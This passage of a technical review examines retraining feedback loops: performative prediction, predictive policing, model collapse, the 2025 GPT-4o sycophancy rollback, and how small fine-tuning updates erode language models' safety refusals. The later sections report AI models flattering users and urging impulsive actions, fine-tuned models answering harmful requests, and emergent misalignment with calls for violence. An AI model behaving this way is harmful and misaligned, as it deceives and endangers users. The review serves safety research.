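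The first formula compares all models on the same data, whereas the second evaluates each model on the data its own deployment would produce. A developer can therefore check stability by deploying one model and retraining once. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimality is much harder to certify, because the developer would have to know how people would respond to every other model.

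Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map $D$ never changes, so deploying the same model in two different years must produce the same data. The data are nonstationary, but a fixed rule generates them. Researchers in adaptive control used the same approach when they treated the controller's gain as one more state variable.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

In an example from the same paper, a feature $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an outcome happens with probability $1/2 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)x$. The model forecasts a probability of $1/2 + \theta x$, and the loss is the squared error. Here $\mu$ measures the link between feature and outcome without any model, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome.

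Take $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The best fit to the data produced by $\theta_t$ is $\theta_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.25\,\theta_t$.

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast for $x=+1$ | Actual frequency | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| After two | 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.2328 |
| After three | 0.131 | 63.1% | 63.3% | 0.2324 |
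| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The stable model's forecasts match the observed frequencies. The optimal model's forecasts are too extreme, at 70% where the frequency is 65%, but they push outcomes further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. If the developer installed the optimal model and then retrained, $\theta$ would fall to 0.15 and continue towards 0.133, so routine retraining would replace the better model with a worse one.

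Neither the stable model nor the optimal model is necessarily safe. Suppose that the outcome is a loan default and that $x=+1$ marks one group of borrowers. Without the model's influence, 60% of this group would default. The stable model raises this to 63.3% and the optimal model to 65%, while defaults in the other group fall by the same amounts. Both models would violate a regulator's limit of 62% in any group, because the loss counts only errors in forecasting defaults, not the defaults themselves.

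Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note earlier proofs that a stable model can even have the highest loss of all. The coin shows this when $\mu = 0$, $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and $\theta$ is kept between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.6, so the loop settles at a forecast of 50% for everybody, with a loss of 0.25. Forecasting 100% for $x=+1$ and 0% for $x=-1$ would produce frequencies of 80% and 20%, and a loss of 0.2.

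Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where the loss changes by at most $L_z$ when a data point moves by one unit, and $\gamma$ is the curvature defined below. For the coin in the table, the bound is 0.5 and the true gap is 0.067.

### Why a gain below one is enough

The convergence theorem uses three numbers. The curvature $\gamma$ is the minimum rate at which the slope of the loss increases as a parameter moves, and the loss is strongly convex if $\gamma$ is positive. The smoothness $\beta$ is the most the slope can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points must move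 to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the developer changes the deployed model by one unit. The data shift by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slope of the loss at the old minimum changes by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Because the slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the new minimum lies at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ away. If $G(\theta)$ is the model that retraining produces from $\theta$, then

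$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \rho\,\|\theta - \theta'\|, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}.$$

$\rho$ is an upper limit on the gain of the feedback loop. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the gain is below one, so each retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. In the coin example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so $\rho = \varepsilon = 0.25$, and the distance to 0.133 is multiplied by 0.25 from one row to the next.

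Predictions can also push outcomes in the opposite direction. If a navigation app predicts a fast trip on a road and sends enough drivers there to jam it, the trip becomes slower. The gain is then negative, and each retrained model overshoots in the opposite direction from the last. These overshoots shrink with a gain of $-0.5$ and grow with a gain of $-1.2$.

A loop that barely meets the condition still settles, but slowly, and it magnifies retraining errors. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which studies several agents retraining at once, proves that if each retraining misses its target by at most $\eta$, the models end up within $\eta/(1-\rho)$ of equilibrium.

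| Gain | Retrainings needed to remove 99% of the starting error | Lasting error if each retraining is off by up to 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | Up to 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 7 | Up to 2 |
| 0.9 | 44 | Up to 10 |
| 0.99 | 459 | Up to 100 |

If a lender retrains its model every quarter with a gain of 0.9, the model would take 11 years to settle. The gain also determines whether a developer can attach valid uncertainty ranges to the model's predictions, according to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026).

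### What happens when the condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. Without curvature, it can fail however weakly the model influences its data. If the loss is linear in $\theta$, its minimum is at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny shift in the data can reverse the slope and move the minimum to the other end. In their example, the models jump between $-1$ and $1$ forever.

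Retraining can also fail to settle when the response to a prediction jumps. Suppose the model predicts a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if $\theta$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo argue that such jumps are common, because many institutions act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that level.

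If the data respond smoothly but strongly to the model, a stable model exists under mild conditions, though finding it may be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once $\rho$ is slightly above one, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. The paper also proves that any method would need exponentially many retrainings in the worst case. Both results concern the hardest cases, so a particular loop with $\rho$ above one may still settle quickly.

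### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted. The model used ten features, and simulated applicants could change three of them: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real-estate loans. Each applicant lowered their predicted risk, subject to a penalty that grew with the square of the change. This moved the three features from $x$ to $x - \varepsilon\theta$ but left the applicant's actual chance of default the same.

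The model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which gave a curvature of $\gamma = 1000/18{,}357$, or about 0.054. Since $\beta$ was at least 2, the theorem required $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.027. Only one of the tested values, 0.01, met this condition. At that value, a parameter of 1 moves a feature by a hundredth of its standard deviation, so applicants hardly respond.

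Retraining converged within a few rounds at small values of $\varepsilon$, including some that failed the theorem's condition, and diverged at large ones. The condition was therefore stricter than necessary here, much like the conditions on slow variation for the rotating matrix. In a version with two features, a small $\varepsilon$ led to a stable model close to the optimal one, and a large $\varepsilon$ made the models oscillate. The simulation is weak evidence about real lending, because the researchers chose how applicants responded and made that response immediate and identical from round to round.

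### Damping a strong loop

The penalty in the credit model suggests a remedy, which is to add curvature until the gain falls below one. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. If $q$ is the part of the watch time that comes from the video's quality and $b$ is the strength of the influence, a prediction $f$ leads to an average watch time of $q + bf$. With a penalty of $\delta f^2$ on large predictions, retraining gives

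$$f_{t+1} = \frac{q + b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The gain is $b/(1+\delta)$. With $b = 1.5$ and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With $\delta = 1$, the gain falls to 0.75 and the predictions settle at $2q$. They then rank the videos correctly by quality, but people watch for $4q$, twice as long as predicted. Such predictions may be good enough for ranking videos, but a bank that needs a true probability of default can't use a model that is wrong by a factor of two.

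Leakage in adaptive controllers involves the same tradeoff, since it keeps the parameters bounded but sacrifices exact tracking. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty may remove the equilibria that made the model useful. Hardt's calculation also assumes that the response is linear in the prediction, although he extends it to some nonlinear cases.

### Stability without the weak-influence condition

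Farina and Perdomo make no assumptions about how people respond, and in exchange they accept a weaker kind of stability. Their result uses regret, a standard measure for algorithms that learn from one example after another. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. A no-regret algorithm's average regret goes to zero whatever data arrive, even if the data depend on the models it has already deployed.

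Suppose the developer runs such an algorithm for $T$ rounds and then picks one of the $T$ models at random for each new prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable, on average, to within the regret divided by $T$. This works because the algorithm's guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including the data its own models cause, and because the sampling noise averages out.

One suitable algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest batch. In the threshold example, starting from 0, it gives 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, and the models approach one half. The outcomes, however, keep switching between 0 and 1, because each new model falls on one side of the cutoff or the other. If one of those outcomes were dangerous, it would keep recurring under a mixture that counts as stable.

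The guarantee means that no single replacement model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. Deploying a replacement would have produced different data, so the mixture may not be optimal. Individual models in it may be poor, and two identical applicants may get different scores because the developer drew different models for them. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to people who respond to the whole history of models. The extended result covers the average over the sequence and doesn't imply that the data converge.

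The result requires a bounded loss and an algorithm with low regret. Such algorithms are well understood for convex losses, which large neural networks generally don't have. They can also be slow. For a convex loss, gradient descent leaves a gap of at most $1.5\,GD/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ deployments, where $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $D$ is the width of the parameter range. This bound guarantees a gap of at most 1% of $GD$ only after 22,500 deployments.

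### Fewer deployments

A large platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore proposes a method that needs few deployments. The developer deploys a trial model, measures the average slope of the loss on the resulting data, and uses the slope to rule out part of the parameter range. The developer repeats this until very little of the range remains, then computes how often to use each trial model, without further deployments.

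The number of deployments grows roughly as $d\log(1/a)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $a$ is the gap the developer will tolerate. Reducing the gap from 1% to 0.01% about doubles the number of deployments, whereas the same reduction multiplies the number by 10,000 for gradient descent on a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when the required accuracy is high, no method can do much better in the worst case. Because the number of deployments grows with $d$, the method is practical for a credit score with ten features but not for a network with a billion parameters.

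If $\rho$ is at most one, the developer can average the parameters of the resulting mixture to get a single stable model, even when $\rho$ is one and ordinary retraining may never settle. The loss must still be convex. Farina and Perdomo construct a nonconvex loss for which every mixture leaves a gap of at least 1/4.

The search itself is a safety concern because the method does not limit how much a trial model's predictions can harm the people who receive them. A developer would have to test each trial model separately or confine the search to parameters already known to be acceptable. The "eventually bounded" controllers had a similar weakness, since their theorems did not limit the system's behavior before the bound took effect.

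### When the world also drifts

Borrowers default for reasons that have nothing to do with a bank's model, such as a recession. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore let part of the data change by itself. In round $t$, a share $w_t$ of the data comes from an outside source $P_t$ and the rest responds to the model:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-w_t)\,D(\theta) + w_t P_t.$$

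The outside share weakens the loop, because the limit on the gain becomes $(1-w_t)\rho$. A loop with $\rho = 1.2$ meets the condition for convergence if more than a sixth of the data always comes from outside. But the stable model now moves whenever $P_t$ changes, and retraining has to chase it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss, compared with the moving stable models, by

$$\frac{L}{1-\bar\rho}\,\bigl(\text{starting distance} + \text{total distance the stable model moves}\bigr),$$

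where $\bar\rho$ is the largest gain and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the model. If the outside drift dies out quickly enough, the total stays finite. If the drift continues at a steady pace, the bound keeps growing and the models never catch up.

In a loop of the same form as the coin example, if $\mu$ rises by 0.001 each round, the model lags behind the stable one by $0.001/(1-\rho)^2$. That lag is about 0.002 when the gain $\rho$ is 0.25 and 0.1 when it is 0.9. Adaptive controllers similarly had an error bound that grew with the rate of drift in the plant.

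Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit-card records from 30,000 people, again with a modelled response. When the outside group changed at random every round, retraining did better the faster that group's share shrank. When the outside group stayed the same, retraining did best if all the data came from it. They measured success against the stable models, so a good result doesn't mean the predictions were accurate.

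They also give methods for tracking the optimal model. One deploys a slightly different model to each half of the population and compares the losses. The comparison shows how people respond, but it requires experimenting on them in every round. The guarantee also requires the loss to remain convex after their response is taken into account.

Drift also makes the gain harder to measure. Hardt shows that, if the response is linear and fixed, two retrainings are enough to find it. The coin's first three models were 0, 0.1 and 0.125, so the changes were 0.1 and 0.025, and their ratio gives the gain, 0.25. A developer could use this check to stop a diverging loop early. But if $\mu$ had risen by 0.01 between the two retrainings, the ratio would have been 0.35. If the true gain were 1.1 and $\mu$ had fallen by 0.03, the ratio would have been 0.8, and the developer would have mistaken an unstable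 loop for a stable one.

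## What have retraining loops done in practice?

Police departments and AI developers both retrain models on data that the models helped to create. The evidence below on predictive policing comes from a mathematical model and simulations, while the evidence on models trained on generated text and images comes mostly from experiments on small models. One chatbot trained partly on its users' approval went wrong after release, but the explanation comes from the company that released it.

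### Patrols that create their own records

A predictive policing system forecasts crime from past records and sends officers where the forecast is highest. The officers record the crimes they find there, and those records feed the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a crime record from one of two districts. Every day the department draws a ball to decide where to send its only officer, then puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds a ball of that district's colour.

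Suppose that both districts have the same amount of crime and, for simplicity, that the officer finds one crime on every visit.

| Day | Chance of visiting A | District visited | Records from A afterwards | Records from B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | B | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | A | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 67% | A | 5 | 2 |

On day 6 the officer goes to district A with a probability of 71%. That probability has no tendency to return to 50%, because the department finds more crime where it patrols more. As records accumulate, each new one changes the split less, so the split settles. If each district starts with one record, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. A longer history doesn't help if it is biased. With 609 old records from one district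 and 379 from the other, the first would keep about 62% of the patrols indefinitely, even though both have equal crime.

This loop has a gain of one, which means that, on average, an error in today's split carries over in full to tomorrow's. The convergence theorem in the previous section doesn't cover the urn because the standard framework, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, has no memory of earlier models.

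If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its share of patrols tends to 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove this for crime rates of 10% and 11%, but their proof doesn't establish how long it takes. The loop is much faster when the department discards old records. If the department starts with one record from each district and never deletes any, the second district will typically need tens of billions of records to reach a 90% share. If it instead made many patrols per round and used only the latest round's records, each round would multiply the ratio of patrols by 1.1, and the share would reach 90% after about 23 rounds.

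Ensign and colleagues ran their simulations on data from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most past incidents had 609 and 379 records, and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Patrols assigned in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first district, but in an urn that also lost 1% of its balls each round, that district's share approached 100%. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of records. Over 300 simulated years, its allocations varied widely from run to run.

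Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer went. If reports and patrol records count equally, the urn formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of the patrols, which is close to the right share. However, this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate whatever the police do.

### Correcting for where the officers went

The correction is to discard patrol records in proportion to how heavily the department patrols each district. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. The officers bring back 90 records from A and 10 from B. The department keeps each record from A with a probability of 10% and each from B with a probability of 90%, which leaves about nine from each. The remaining records reflect crime, however unequal the patrols were. In the simulations, the corrected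 urn approached the true split, and the corrected PredPol fluctuated around it.

The correction discards about 82 of the 100 records in this example. It also accounts only for how often officers visit. If officers record twice as many of the offences they could find in A as in B, the corrected system will learn that A has twice the crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail once recorded crime stops tracking real crime. They also left out interactions between types of crime and systems that use more than a count of incidents.

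In this loop, the delay is the day between a patrol and the next forecast, and the missing measurement is crime in the district the officer didn't visit. The control-loop description explains the simulated outcome, because correcting only what feeds back stops the runaway. It doesn't show that the same loop determines patrols in a real city, where commanders may override forecasts and officers differ in what they record.

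### How generated data loses rare cases

A language model trained only on its predecessor's output resembles the urn that forgets. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a million items, and a developer generates a million items to train the next model. The phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing among them, and if it doesn't appear, no later model in the chain can learn it. By the tenth generation, the chance that it has vanished is about 84%. The gain is again one, because the phrase becomes much more common in a few chains, which keeps its average frequency across many chains the same.

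*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result model collapse. The model loses rare cases first, and if retraining continues without fresh data, it eventually produces a single outcome. A model too simple to represent the data, or a training method that doesn't find the best fit, can add to the sampling error.

One experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage in the training set, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that the original model would never have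 produced. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss worse because it favors highly probable continuations and tends to leave out unusual ones. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that cautious sampling settings in general remove rare cases from the next training set.

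### Keeping the original data

Developers usually keep their old data when they generate new data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing the data in every round with adding each round's output to the existing data. The experiments trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Replacing the data raised every model's error, while accumulating it kept the error steady or lowered it. The larger dataset explained only part of the benefit, since models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

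A simpler case, where each model fits a straight line to noisy data, shows why. When data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its noise adds less error. The table gives the approximate error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Models trained so far | Replace the data | Generate a larger set each time, without the originals | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
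| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The last column never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The middle column grows without limit, but only as fast as a logarithm.

The experiments only partly support the theorem. A face-image generator's error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated. Its images still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. The "original" stories in the language experiments were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so those experiments don't show how well accumulation preserves the rare parts of human writing.

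### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Nine months after Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) noted that the field still had no general definition.

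The most pessimistic result is "strong model collapse", a 2024 theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues that a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts that share as low as 0.1%. A simple average shows how this can happen. If 0.1% of the measurements come from a source that is wrong by one unit, the average is wrong by 0.001 however many measurements there are. If individual measurements vary by about one unit, sampling noise hides that error until there are about a million measurements. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) starts from the same theorem and also finds ways synthetic data may help.

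So accumulation can keep the error bounded, but synthetic data still prevents it from falling below a certain level. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test than bounded error: it compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a single chain of models instead of the average over many, because a developer trains only one. The example of the vanishing phrase supports that view, since the phrase's average frequency never changed.

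Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, because developers keep their real data and filter what they add. They calculate that, in the simplest model of collapse, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But total collapse is the last stage, and a rare phrase can disappear in one generation. More important for safety than the forecast about average error, they expect models to lose some rare data, and they say that nobody knows how much or how quickly.

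The largest experiment, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Models trained on two-thirds machine-written textbooks did worse than those trained on web text. A plausible reason is that a rephrased page keeps some of the unusual content of the human original, whereas the textbooks were generated from little more than keywords. The experiment tested only one round of training on machine-generated text, so it can't show whether such losses compound over repeated rounds.

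### When old data slows the correction

Hardt applies the stable-signal analysis from the previous section to language models. These results are proofs, with no experiments. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of real text, $P_t$ the current model, and $\lambda$ the share of generated text in the next training set. With unlimited data, retraining gives

$$P_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)P^* + \lambda P_t.$$

The gain is $\lambda$, the generated share of the data, so with 90% generated data, each retraining still removes a tenth of the model's error. The share of real data may even shrink over time, provided it doesn't shrink too fast.

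Keeping all the old data makes this correction much slower. If each round adds $r$ units of real text and $g$ units of generated text to the pool, the error after $t$ rounds falls in proportion to $t^{-r/(r+g)}$. When a tenth of the text added each round is real, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' advice to keep all the data is compatible with this, because they start with good data and want to protect it from noise, while Hardt asks how quickly real data can correct a model that starts out wrong. Keeping old data preserves the first data collected, which helps if those data were good, but not if they contained 609 records from one district and 379 from another with equal crime.

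The delay in this loop is the time generated text takes to reach a later model's training set. Developers may not know the gain, because they often can't tell which web text is machine-generated. The loop also lacks a measurement of performance on rare cases, which barely affects average error. Xie and Hu suggest monitoring accuracy on rare names and topics, the number of distinct phrases, and the entropy of the output.

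The control-loop description explains part of this outcome. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed what was fed back into training, the error changed too. But a gain shows only whether existing errors grow or fade, not where they come from. With $\lambda = 1$, Hardt's model never moves, because unlimited data contain no sampling noise. A real model trained on its own output drifts, much as an adaptive controller's estimates drift when its measurements don't correct them.

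### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes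 favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be the amount of flattery. Suppose that the main signal scores a response at $-s^2$, that users' ratings score it at $s$, and that the ratings have weight $w$. Training then maximises

$$-(1-w)s^2 + ws,$$

which is highest at $s = w/(2(1-w))$. Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.3 almost quadruples the flattery, from 0.06 to 0.21.

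The checks before release gave mixed results.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update, giving the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

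No one measured whether the answers were good for the people who received them. The user trial couldn't measure this because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, much the same evidence that the new reward signal used. The trial and the training could therefore miss the same problems, like the camera and radar retrained on the same data.

The gain depends on how strongly the ratings influence training, and OpenAI published no figure for it. The delay is harder to fix because a user can rate an answer within seconds, but the harm from bad encouragement may take weeks to appear. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what OpenAI wants to measure, but the results will arrive later, perhaps after the next update.

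Describing this case as a control loop mostly restates what happened. In the invented example, a single round of training produces flattery because the reward favours it, even if users' reactions to one model don't shape the next. OpenAI's accounts include no comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, so the ratings' effect can't be separated from that of the other changes. The company also withdrew the update before another round could show whether people used to a flattering model would have rated an even more flattering one higher.

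## How far can a weight update move a model from its tested behaviour?

A weight update can change behaviour that has little to do with the data used for the update. In one experiment, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests a model answered from 6% to 75%. Other updates of a similar size did no measurable harm. The GPT-4o update changed behaviour close to what its new reward measured, but changes that nobody would think to look for are harder to cover in a safety argument.

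### Why a local change spreads

A model's skills and its refusals depend on many of the same weights. Suppose a small model has two weights, $w$, and its tendency to comply with a request $x$ is the score $w\cdot x$. Let $(1, 0)$ stand for a harmless instruction, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ for two kinds of harmful request. Training that raises the harmless instruction's score by 1 changes $w$ by $(1, 0)$. This also raises the scores of both harmful requests by 0.6, although the training data contained no harmful requests.

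The developer could add examples that keep the first harmful score unchanged. The update is then $(1, -0.75)$, and the second harmful score rises by 1.2, twice as much as before. If the developer tests only the first kind of request, they will think the problem is solved.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in weight space that affect safety and nothing else. In five small Llama and Qwen models, they identified the strongest directions of the weight change that alignment or safety training had produced. Fine-tuning confined to those directions was unusually effective both at teaching mathematics and at making a model harmful. When they fine-tuned models on a mixture with 20% harmful data and then removed those directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

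Even an update that starts out perpendicular to the safety-relevant directions may not stay perpendicular. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the curvature of the training objective bends the path towards them. The drift grows with the square of the training time $t$, and the damage grows with the square of the drift, so early in training the damage grows at least as fast as $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, and a check after the first few steps could easily miss the problem.

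### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave early evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly did somewhat less damage. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning seemed to weaken most.

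*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with only 100 Alpaca examples, but the effect depended heavily on the training method. The paper compared full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | Knowledge test (MMLU), before and after 100 examples |
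|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6, 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6, 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3, 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3, 74.2 |

Training all of Llama's weights also lowered its general knowledge score by almost 14 points, so a developer who checked ordinary performance would probably have rejected that update. The Qwen result is harder to dismiss because its knowledge score fell by less than 5 points while its refusals mostly disappeared. With LoRA, both models became slightly safer after 100 examples. At 5,000 examples, that protection largely held for Qwen but not for Llama.

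A perfect test result before the update did not prevent harmful answers after it. Guo and colleagues gave some copies of the models extra safety training, and these copies then answered none of the harmful requests in the test. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the same copies answered between 60% and 86% of them.

### Repairs, and mixed results in medicine

The lost refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful responses back to zero after the 100-example update, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example update. In one model, starting each response with an apology such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, so fine-tuning can't have erased everything the refusals depended on. In another model, the same change cut it only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

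Qi and colleagues had less success mixing safety examples into the training data. Adding 250 to 1,000 of them to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring responses from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead corrects each update during training, using a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities on a few safety examples. With 20 examples, the harmful score was 3.5 and task accuracy was 94%. Training on the refusal text alone gave a harmful score of 31.5 with the same data. Matching all the probabilities constrains the model more tightly than matching one refusal, which may be why so few examples were enough. But restoring the refusals in a test need not restore the others, as the two-weight model shows.

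Fine-tuning models for actual medical use has made some less safe and others safer. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical models had become less safe, while UltraMedical fine-tuning had consistently improved safety.

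*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about UltraMedical. The UltraMedical version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 61.2% of high-risk medical queries, compared with 1.6% for the original model and 4.8% for a different medical fine-tune of it. The two conclusions may differ because the tests did, since controlling a robot attendant and answering dangerous medical questions are different tasks. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing such damage, uses several safety benchmarks because a single one summarises safety unreliably. A developer couldn't have predicted these results just from knowing that the training data were medical.

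### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have broader effects than a greater willingness to answer harmful requests. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then gave harmful responses to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions advice to use violence to make quick money and calls for an end to humanity. A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

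Most of the answers were still normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers counted as misaligned on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards to show the effect, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.
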